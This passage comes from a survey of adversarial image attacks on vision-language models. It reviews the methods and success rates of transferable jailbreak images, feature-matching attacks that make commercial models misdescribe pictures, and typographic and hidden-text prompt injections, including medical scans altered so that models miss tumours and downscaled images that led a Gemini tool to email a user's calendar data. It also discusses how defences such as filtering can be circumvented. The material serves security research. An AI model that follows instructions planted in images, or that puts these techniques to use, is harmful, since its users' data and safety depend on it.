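| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the template caused nearly all of the increase. On the other three models that Cui and colleagues had not attacked, the picture caused most of it. Two of these belong to the same Qwen family as the attacked model but were trained separately, and the third, GLM-4.1V, comes from a different developer. The harm looked smaller under a second scoring rule, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. GLM-4.1V's average rose from 0.02 to 0.19 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.02 to 0.27.

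The baseline also varies greatly between sets of requests. On another set, SafeBench, the attack succeeded 71.1% of the time on average across five models other than the attacked one, but plain requests succeeded 40.6% of the time.

The evidence on commercial models is thinner. Cui and colleagues tested three, all from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges, and left out the most harmful requests:

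| Model | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so the rise for Claude 3 Haiku would be five answers. Only open models were tested with the template but no picture, so the template alone could explain some or all of the rise on the commercial models.

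Cui and colleagues also reran two older attacks on the same models. The picture attack of Qi and colleagues failed even on the model the picture was computed on, with a success rate of 0.95% on SafeBench, so its small effect on other models is almost no evidence about transfer. The second attack, UMK, computes a picture and a text string together. It succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the attacked model but on only 20.0% on other models, half the rate for plain requests.

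These results conflict less with Schaeffer's than the paper's title suggests. Without the restrictions on the picture, UltraBreak averaged 29.9% on the unattacked models in the AdvBench comparison, only a few points more than the template alone. So Cui and colleagues also found that a largely unrestricted picture transfers poorly. They add evidence that a restricted picture can transfer better, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had left open.

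The UltraBreak results conflict with the broader suggestion that images are a poor route for transferable jailbreaks. The two studies cannot resolve this conflict because they used different models, requests and judges, and only one used a text template. A direct test would run the UltraBreak image on the Prismatic models with plain requests and the original scoring.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing it

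Prompt injection adds another difficulty because the attacker wants a particular result. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured separately how often an altered image changed a model's answer and how often it put the attacker's chosen phrase into the answer.

They began with seven phrases, such as a web address and a false claim about an election. For each phrase they computed a picture on two, three or four small open models at once. A second program, borrowed from an earlier attack called AnyAttack, turned that picture into a perturbation within 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. They then asked the models harmless questions about the original and altered versions, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers:

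| What happened to the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A judge model found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the attacker's idea appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The chosen phrase appeared almost word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Some of the 50 traces are weak. When the target phrase was an advertisement, for example, a description that mentioned "advertisements and posters" counted as a trace. Both exact successes involved a web address and a screenshot of computer code. Liu and Lao suggest that the model was already likely to transcribe text from the screenshot, which made it easier for the address to appear in the output.

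This attack's success rate would be 66% if any changed answer counted as a success, but it almost never did what the attacker wanted. The transfer rates in Mittal and colleagues' rerun of CroPA also count wrong outputs of any kind, so they don't show how often the attack produced the intended output.

VisInject doesn't test transfer, because every model that answered the questions had also been used to compute the picture. It also doesn't show that precise injection is generally this rare, since Bailey and colleagues had full access to an open model and made it produce exact sentences. Liu and Lao think the borrowed program loses much of the original signal when it converts the picture into a perturbation. One of the four models, BLIP-2, showed no detectable change in its answers across 2,205 pairs, and the researchers could not tell whether its design or the conversion was responsible.

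Liu and Lao's only trial on a commercial model was a single upload to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The model read the code correctly. Its reply mentioned the distortion but not the planted address. Liu and Lao did not keep the transcript, so the trial adds little evidence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers. The paper describes a check of its ratings against "a human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7. The two models agreed fairly well on which answers contained the planted idea, but this does not replace a check by a human.

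### Planted sentences on commercial models

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on models whose weights the researchers could not see. Their attack prints the target sentence across the picture so faintly that a person would probably miss it. It then adds a perturbation, computed on three public CLIP-type encoders, that moves the picture's encoding closer to the encodings of the sentence and of an image showing it. The faint text and the perturbation together stay within 16/255.

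They used two tasks, each with 100 pictures. In the first, the model had to describe a picture, and the attacker wanted it to output a recommendation, such as to search for a conference website. In the second, it had to answer a science question, and the attacker wanted it to say that none of the options was right. A language model scored how closely each answer matched the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success:

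| Model | Description: success | Description: average score | Question: success | Question: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

Judging by the average scores, successes were closer matches in the science questions than in the descriptions. For the science questions, the average is almost equal to the success rate, so nearly every success must have been a close match. For the descriptions, GPT-4o's successful answers cannot have averaged more than about 0.46, so many must have matched the target only loosely, even though Ding and colleagues present this as a test of whether the model outputs the exact sentence. The success rates held up reasonably well when they repeated the description task with 1,000 pictures, at 64.7% for GPT-4o,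 54.4% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Gemini 2.5.

These figures are compatible with the failures that Schaeffer and Rando reported. A jailbreak image has to overcome a model's refusals, but none of Ding's target sentences would trigger a refusal. The model only had to perceive some words and repeat them.

The method is also closer to a misperception attack than to a jailbreak. When Ding and colleagues removed the part that matches the image's encoding to that of a picture of the sentence, the success rate on GPT-4o's descriptions fell from 74% to 22%. Removing the faint text lowered it only to 54%. Two older misperception attacks, adapted to the same target, reached between 22% and 69% on the GPT and Gemini models. The attack therefore seems to work mainly by making the encoder register text that a person would not notice. Encoders trained on similar captioned images may well respond the same way.

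All the figures given here for UltraBreak and Ding's attack come from the groups that built them. Neither group tested the other's attack, and Liu and Lao tested neither. Ding's result has indirect support, though, because the older misperception attacks from other researchers had some success with the same target.

Claude 4.5 resisted the attacks in both tasks almost completely, and the experiments do not show why. Its encoder may differ more from CLIP than the other models' encoders do, or the model may have detected the words and ignored them.

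When the attack succeeded, the model only produced a sentence for its user to read. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the model would carry out a planted instruction itself, for instance by opening the website it recommended.

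## Images optimised to change what a model sees: tests on commercial models

Ding and colleagues' planted sentences seem to have worked because the encoder detected words that a person would miss. An attacker can also try to make the encoder register a different picture, so that the model describes a harbour when the user has uploaded a photo of a parrot. Several teams have reported that these attacks transfer to GPT, Gemini and Claude, although jailbreak images computed on open models mostly failed to transfer.

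### How the attack works

The attacker starts with two photographs: a source, which people will see, and a target, which the model should describe. A program adjusts the pixels of the source until several public encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for the target. The attacker then sends the altered source to a closed model and hopes that its encoder has learned similar features. Most published versions solve an extended form of the problem given earlier for Zhang and colleagues' attack:

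$$\min_{x} \sum_{m} w_m \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(g_m(T(x)),\, g_m(x_{\text{target}})\big) + \lambda\, D_m\big(T(x),\, x_{\text{target}}\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The vector $g_m(x)$ is encoder $m$'s summary of the whole picture, and the cosine measures how similar two summaries are. $D_m$ compares the vectors for parts of the pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how much that comparison counts. The weight $w_m$ sets how much encoder $m$ counts. $T$ is a random change to the picture, such as a crop, and the program picks a new one at every step. The simplest version uses one encoder, applies no random change and sets $\lambda$ to zero.

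### From Bard to M-Attack

In 2023 Zhao, Pang and colleagues published AttackVLM, which matched pictures on public encoders and transferred to open chat models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. According to Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, later researchers took up its finding that matching a target picture transfers better than matching a written description. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.)

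In the same year, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard. Their attack, SSA-CWA, used several encoders at once and succeeded 22% of the time, while Bard rejected 5% of the pictures. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures but criticises such studies because their scoring looked for the picture's main object in the answer without clearly defining what that object was. The 22% is therefore evidence that a commercial system could be misled, but it can't be compared with the later rates.

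Li and colleagues at MBZUAI, a university in the United Arab Emirates, examined why such attacks usually failed. They found that the perturbations looked like evenly spread noise and that the closed models often gave vague answers. When images from AnyAttack, an older attack, failed on Gemini 2.0, 76% of the answers used words such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 13% on GPT-4o.

Their own method, M-Attack, crops a random region covering at least half of the source at each step, enlarges it to full size and compares it with the target. Each large region therefore has to resemble the target on its own, which leaves recognisable shapes in the perturbation. Without this step, the altered picture scored as closer to the target on the public encoders, but most attacks on closed models failed. The optimisation had evidently found changes that worked only on the encoders it used. The restrictions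 that Cui and colleagues placed on their UltraBreak image addressed the same problem.

M-Attack also relies on several encoders. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) later ran it with one CLIP encoder instead of the usual three. This version succeeded on only 1% or 2% of pictures for each of three commercial models, compared with 23% to 49% with all three. This helps explain why AttackVLM, which uses one encoder at a time, does so poorly on commercial models.

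M-Attack's reported success rates were 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers), 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5.

Two successors often appear beside it in later comparisons. FOA-Attack, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the comparison of parts. It sorts each picture's part vectors into a few groups, with centres $a_i$ in the altered picture and $b_j$ in the target, and computes

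$$D = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of group $i$ that the program pairs with group $j$. The program looks for the pairing with the lowest total cost. M-Attack-V2, from M-Attack's own group, concentrates on fine detail.

### What counts as a success

Li and colleagues had each commercial model describe both the altered source image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's instructions were to give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but aren't highly similar, and 0.5 to 0.7 to texts on the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. A description of a busy street might therefore count as a success when the target showed a bicycle shop.

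Li and colleagues tested several thresholds on 1,000 pictures. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent:

| Similarity required | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 29% of M-Attack's successes and 80% of AnyAttack's. The higher threshold is a much better match for the claim that the model reported the target's subject.

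Li and colleagues also labelled 100 target pictures by hand with several keywords each, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-4o, 82% of the answers to M-Attack's pictures matched at least one keyword, 54% matched at least half, and only 13% matched them all. The 13% may understate how often the attack conveyed the whole scene, because even a correct description of the target can leave out a keyword. The threshold of 0.9 may also understate the attack's success, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture may score below it.

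A low threshold can also count failures as successes. Yuan and colleagues tried four older attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, on a range of models. At a threshold of 0.3, each attack was counted as successful at most 11% of the time on every model except Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the rates were 54% to 68%. Gemma's descriptions most likely scored as similar whether or not the attack had worked. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates on Gemma fell to between 9% and 16%.

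The automated judge seems less of a problem than the choice of threshold. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement.

### What other groups measured

Yuan's team, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, and Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, have each rerun M-Attack as a baseline on newer commercial models. None of these three teams shares an author with M-Attack. Other parts of this literature are less independent. Jia led both FOA-Attack and its 2026 successor and co-authored AdvDiffVLM, another attack in these comparisons. Pang and Du worked on both AttackVLM and FOA-Attack.

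The table gives success rates in per cent, with the model in brackets:

| Attack | Tested by | Pairs | Threshold | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Li and colleagues (its authors) | 100 | 0.3 | 95 (4o) | 78 (2.0) | 29 (3.5) |
| M-Attack | Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3 | 55.4 (5.4) | 67.2 (3 Flash) | 77.0 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| M-Attack | Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 23.4 (5.4) | 26.8 (3 Flash) | 42.1 (Sonnet 4.6) |
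| M-Attack | Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 21.9 (5.4) | 30.9 (3.5 Flash) | 42.5 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| M-Attack | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 100 | 0.3 | 96 (5) | 81 (3.5 Flash) | 9 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| AnyAttack | Li and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 42 (4o) | 48 (2.0) | 23 (3.5) |
| AnyAttack | Yuan and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 9 (5.4) | 4 (3 Flash) | 7 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| AnyAttack | Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 (5.4) | 0.4 (3.5 Flash) | 0.8 (Sonnet 4.6) |
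| AnyAttack | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 100 | 0.3 | 5 (5) | 31 (3.5 Flash) | 8 (Sonnet 4.6) |

Much of the fall in M-Attack's success rate, from 95% on GPT-4o to about 22% on GPT-5.4, comes from the scoring rather than a failed reproduction. The M-Attack paper's own rate for GPT-4o was 86.8% on 1,000 pictures instead of 100, and 61.4% with the stricter threshold. The remaining drop of about 40 points coincided with the change of model, although differences in implementation may have contributed. Jia and colleagues got a slightly higher rate, 28.5%, on GPT-5.5.

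On Claude, the trend is the opposite. With 1,000 pictures and a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack succeeded on Claude 3.5 only 5.5% of the time. Yuan's team and Jia's team both got about 42% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Jia's team got 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. A newer model can evidently be easier to mislead than an older one. Anthropic may have adopted an encoder more similar to the public ones, but outsiders can't check this.

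On the two models that both teams tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan's and Jia's rates for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 differ by at most 2.3 percentage points. The rates are this close even though the teams' methods differed. Yuan's team used three public encoders and switched off an option in M-Attack-V2 that gathers extra target pictures, while Jia's team used five encoders and asked for descriptions of no more than 25 words. For M-Attack, this is about as strong as evidence from reruns gets in this field.

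Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results conflict with those of the other teams. Their M-Attack pictures misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% of cases, whereas Yuan and colleagues got 77.0% on the same model at the same threshold. The smaller sample can't account for a gap of that size, and the other two teams got far more than 9% even with the stricter threshold. A difference in set-up or a mistake in one of the studies must be responsible.

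The conflict matters because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack, VISTA, gets its largest advantage on Claude. VISTA hides one part of the source image at a time, asks a model to describe what remains, and allocates more of the perturbation budget to the parts whose removal changed the description most. VISTA succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64% of cases when the open Qwen3-VL wrote the descriptions, and in 70% when Claude itself wrote them, which took 121 queries per image. FOA-Attack succeeded in 20% of cases in the same test, but in 82.2% in Yuan's test at the same threshold. Until someone explains the discrepancy, VISTA's apparent advantage on Claude may owe more to weak baselines than to the new method.

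VISTA's results on GPT-5 also depend on the measure. VISTA, which queried the model, had a success rate of 97%, one percentage point above M-Attack's. But only 39% of GPT-5's answers under VISTA matched at least two of the three target keywords, compared with 63% under M-Attack.

AnyAttack's success rate also fell for several reasons. The method trains a network to produce perturbations, so it doesn't need to optimise each picture separately. Li and colleagues ran it with the encoders named in its own paper, while Jia and colleagues used their own five. The stricter threshold alone cuts its success rate on GPT-4o from 41.9% to 8.2%. But even at the looser threshold of 0.3, Yuan's team got only 9% on GPT-5.4, so AnyAttack probably does work less well on newer GPT models. The original 42% came from a rerun by a competing group.

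On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the baseline attack AdvDiffVLM succeeded 27.7% of the time in Jia's test and 1% in Yuan's. Yuan's team held every attack to a budget of 16/255, while Jia's let AdvDiffVLM keep its original settings, which have no such limit. That difference probably explains most of the gap, so the two results do not contradict each other.

By the grades set out earlier, M-Attack has several independent reruns, and Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich provide a conceptual replication of the general effect.

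### Newer attacks, and the tests of August 2026

The attacks published in 2026 mostly try to make images whose effect doesn't depend on peculiarities of the public encoders. Yuan and colleagues' FRA-Attack filters the gradient at each step, keeping broad patterns and weakening fine ones. At a threshold of 0.5, its success rate was 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacking 1,000 pictures took three hours on four high-end graphics processors, or about 11 seconds per picture.

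Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA makes five copies of the picture at each step, with brightness ranging from a quarter to four times the original, and shifts their colours at random. It then searches for a change that works on all of them. This is meant to make the change less likely to depend on the quirks of one encoder. In a test on 100 pairs, the average success rate on six commercial models was 85.5% with the full method, 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and 69.2% without the comparison of parts.

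In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA and two older attacks on five recent models, with 1,000 pairs each. One of the older attacks, MPCAttack, combines encoders trained in different ways. These are the success rates at a threshold of 0.5, in per cent:

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
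| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

These figures deserve more weight than the 75.0% that IAU-FOA averaged on six slightly older models, because Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by measuring its success on those six. Tuning a method this way uses information from the target models, even if the attacker doesn't query them while computing a particular image. The August models were not used to choose the settings, and IAU-FOA still averaged 66.7% on them. However, only Jia and colleagues have reported results with the attack.

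Tuning also gives new attacks an advantage over their baselines. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack's filter at several strengths on six models, four of them commercial. The best strength gave an average success rate of 69.0%, compared with 62.8% without the filter and 53.5% at the strongest setting. A rival team that picked the wrong strength could easily have concluded that the filter weakened the attack.

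Other teams report similar success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) addresses a harder problem, creating a targeted perturbation that works across many source images, and claims to be the first study of it on closed models.

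Reasoning before answering gave models little or no protection against FRA-Attack. With reasoning switched on, the attack's success rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because the model is already working from a corrupted encoding of the image. A request for a plain description also gives the model little to check the image against.

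### Compression and filtering

A service could try to destroy the perturbation by altering every picture before its model reads it. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences on 100 pairs and averaged the results over six commercial models. These are the attack success rates that remained, in per cent:

| Treatment of the picture | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
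| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Reduction to 16 levels per colour | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Smoothing by total-variation minimisation | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| Median filter over 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| ComDefend, a trained cleaning network | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| DISCO, another trained network | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

The undefended rates are about ten points higher than the same attacks achieved on 1,000 pairs, so these 100 pairs seem easier than average. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

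Ordinary JPEG compression does little to reduce the attacks' success, so many altered pictures would probably still work after being saved again at that quality. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, nearly halves the success of M-Attack-V2, but IAU-FOA still works more than half the time. The trained networks do about as well as this simple filter.

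Yuan and colleagues got a stronger result from a very light blur. On GPT-5.4, it cut the success rates of both FRA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 to below 10%, compared with 44.5% for FRA-Attack without the blur. The blur was less effective on Claude and Gemini. JPEG compression and a slight crop were weaker defences than the blur against both attacks.

None of this shows whether filtering would protect a real service. An attacker who knew which filter the service used could include it among the random changes $T$ and compute a picture that still works after filtering. A filter strong enough to remove the perturbation may also blur small print that customers want the model to read.

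### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

The size of the allowed change makes a great difference. The table gives success rates in per cent for M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3, as its authors measured them, and for FRA-Attack at 0.5, averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Budget | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | FRA-Attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
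| 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 | 60.0 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 80.0 |

Nearly all the headline success rates come from attacks with a budget of 16/255, which lets each colour value change by up to about 6% of its range. Even half that change can be visible in a high-resolution picture, so the claim that these pictures look unchanged to a person is weakest at the budget where the attacks work best. An attacker may not need to hide the change completely, since someone scrolling past a slightly grainy photograph has little reason to suspect it.

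The source pictures come from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, and the researchers resize them to 224 by 224 pixels, many times smaller than a phone photograph. Pictures this small are well within OpenAI's and Anthropic's size limits, so the services don't need to shrink them, which would blur the perturbation. High success rates at this size don't show that the same methods would work as well on a large photograph that the service shrinks.

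Yuan and colleagues randomly paired the source images with targets from MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Random pairing keeps researchers from choosing easy cases, but an attacker would usually want something more specific, such as a particular brand or a named person. An answer that mentions the right kind of object can pass the judge and still be useless to such an attacker. Yuan and colleagues also say their method isn't designed for text-heavy screenshots or line drawings, which are common in the documents people give to assistants.

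The question in these tests is always some version of "Describe this image", which invites the model to report whatever its encoder registered most strongly. A user who asks about one detail, or says what the picture is supposed to show, gives the model more context. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their gains would hold for specific questions or longer conversations. In Zhang and colleagues' example, described earlier, the same altered picture misled Grok with one question but not with another.

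Most of these tests also used programming interfaces, without the prompts, filters and tools of a finished product. But Li and colleagues include screenshots of chat sessions in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 give answers that match the target. These few selected examples show that the attack can work in a chat window, but not how often it does.

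## Attacks that put readable text in an image

Modern vision-language models can read receipts, road signs and handwriting, and an attacker can exploit this by writing words into a picture. The attacker doesn't have to optimise anything, so they need no gradients, surrogate model or graphics processor. The attack also transfers more easily between models, because any model that reads English can read the same words. Large lettering survives resizing and compression.

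The attack works only if the words also influence the model's answer. The model may treat them as a label and describe a bottle of vinegar marked "olive oil" as olive oil. It may also treat them as an instruction, which makes the image a prompt injection. A well-designed assistant would read the instruction without following it and continue with the user's request.

### Early typographic attacks

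In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, and a word visible in a picture often appears in its caption too, so training favored treating the word as evidence of what the picture showed. CLIP only chooses among supplied labels and cannot carry out instructions.

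FigStep, which Gong and colleagues published in 2023, used the same ability to read text in images for jailbreaks. The attacker typesets a forbidden request as a picture and sends it with a harmless typed message asking the model to respond to the picture. Gong and colleagues reasoned that training a model to refuse typed requests might not make it refuse the same words in an image. The attacker here is the user, so no one else's request conflicts with the one in the picture.

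Instructions planted in an image compete with the rest of the model's input. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried visible instructions on two open models, and neither model followed them. Later studies have had more success getting commercial models to follow planted instructions.

### Instructions in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written instruction could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible tumours, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The user asked the model to describe the image, and the planted instruction was to name the organ but call it healthy.

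The researchers put this sentence in the typed prompt, in the picture itself, or in another picture sent just before it. A physician then judged every answer. If a model said that it had ignored the abnormality as instructed, the physician counted the answer as harmless, because a reader would notice the problem. The table shows how often each model failed to report the tumour, in per cent, with the three placements combined:

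| Model | No planted instruction | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The models missed many tumours even without an attack, so only the increase in the miss rate is evidence of injection. That increase ranged from about 35 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 67 on GPT-4o. Putting the sentence in an earlier image was less effective than the other two placements.

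One version of the attack made the sentence hard to see by using dark grey lettering on near-black. The two shades differed by 17 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, almost the same as the 16/255 limit in most optimised attacks. The faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 33% with faint text and 58% with clear text. Claude 3 Opus's was 14% with faint text, which is below its rate without any attack, and 69% with clear text.

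Clusmann and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that reminded the model of its ethical duties. This cut the injection success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content did not help those models either.

The attacker in this scenario must alter the image before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that this could happen at an outside radiology practice, on the way to the hospital or through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could also replace the scan with a healthy patient's. The researchers tested the attack through the companies' web interfaces and APIs, not in a hospital system.

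Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, ran a similar test on newer models. They also used 18 confirmed cancer cases, three for each type of image, and added a comparison with perturbations computed on public encoders. These are their success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Planted instructions | Transferred perturbations |
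|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 44 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48 | 6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69 | 17 |
| MedGemma | 38 | 37 |

Planted instructions succeeded much more often than perturbations on the two Claude models. On MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, the two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often. The figures for planted instructions combine typed sentences with sentences in pictures, so they don't show how well the pictures worked alone. The study is a conference abstract with little detail, but it independently supports the broader finding that planted instructions can change how a model reads a medical image, including on models newer than those Clusmann and colleagues tested.

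In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of weakness with text laid over surgical video. Clusmann and another author of the 2025 study also worked on this one, so it extends the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

An attacker can also hide an instruction from people by exploiting the difference between the picture a user sees and the one the model receives. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after a product shrinks them.

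When a program shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones:

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ are the original pixel values, $y_j$ are the new ones, and $w_{ij}$ are weights that depend on the resizing method. A common method, bicubic resizing, typically calculates each new pixel from a block of 16 original ones. If it shrinks a picture to one eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. Unless the program smooths the picture first, 48 of those 64 have no effect, and the other 16 have unequal weights. An attacker can therefore control what the small picture shows by changing a minority of the pixels in the large one. A person looking at the large picture sees mostly the pixels the attacker left alone.

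This calculation requires knowing how the service resizes pictures, but nothing about the model. Software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, so Trail of Bits uploaded test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles to work out what each product used. Earlier researchers had used image scaling to attack older vision systems, which often required pictures of a fixed size. Quiring and colleagues at TU Braunschweig analysed such attacks in 2020.

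The more a service shrinks a picture, the more room an attacker has to hide text in it. Under the OpenAI limits described earlier, a picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels keeps one pixel in 7.1 for GPT-4o but one in 1.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model would therefore leave fewer pixels unused, although a larger upload might leave more. Trail of Bits did not report a test on an OpenAI product.

The attack worked in demonstrations on Gemini's web interface, API and command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. On Vertex AI Studio, the screen still showed the large, harmless picture while the model processed the small version.

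In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to the Gemini command-line tool, and the model followed an instruction hidden in it and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This happened without the user's approval because the researchers had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a setting that approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits describes this as Zapier's default configuration. According to AllMind, an automated news summary, Google replied that its own default configuration was not vulnerable and that the risk arose only after a user had switched off safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate because they concern different defaults, but the summary is weak evidence of Google's exact position.

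The setting let the instruction cause a theft, but it doesn't explain why the model followed the instruction, which also happened on products without that setting. Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates, so how often this happened is unknown. It also released the program it used to make the pictures, so other groups can repeat the test. The company advises services to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or at least to show users what the model receives. It considers requiring confirmation before sensitive actions a stronger defence, because that also protects against instructions that arrive by other routes.

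### Faint text in browser screenshots

AI browsers can read pages and act on them with the user's own logins. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, October 2025) reported a weakness in one such browser, Perplexity's Comet, whose assistant let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would have trouble seeing. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant followed the instructions.

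The attacker controls only the content of a web page and doesn't need to know what the user will type. However, the attacker must wait for someone to capture an image of that part of the page. If the user is logged in to email or a bank, the assistant can also act in those accounts.

Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet extracted the text from the screenshot with character-recognition software and passed it to the language model with the user's question. They couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, the model received the instruction as ordinary text, and the weakness lay in how the browser assembled its prompt. In that case, a model better at ignoring words in pictures would not have stopped the attack.

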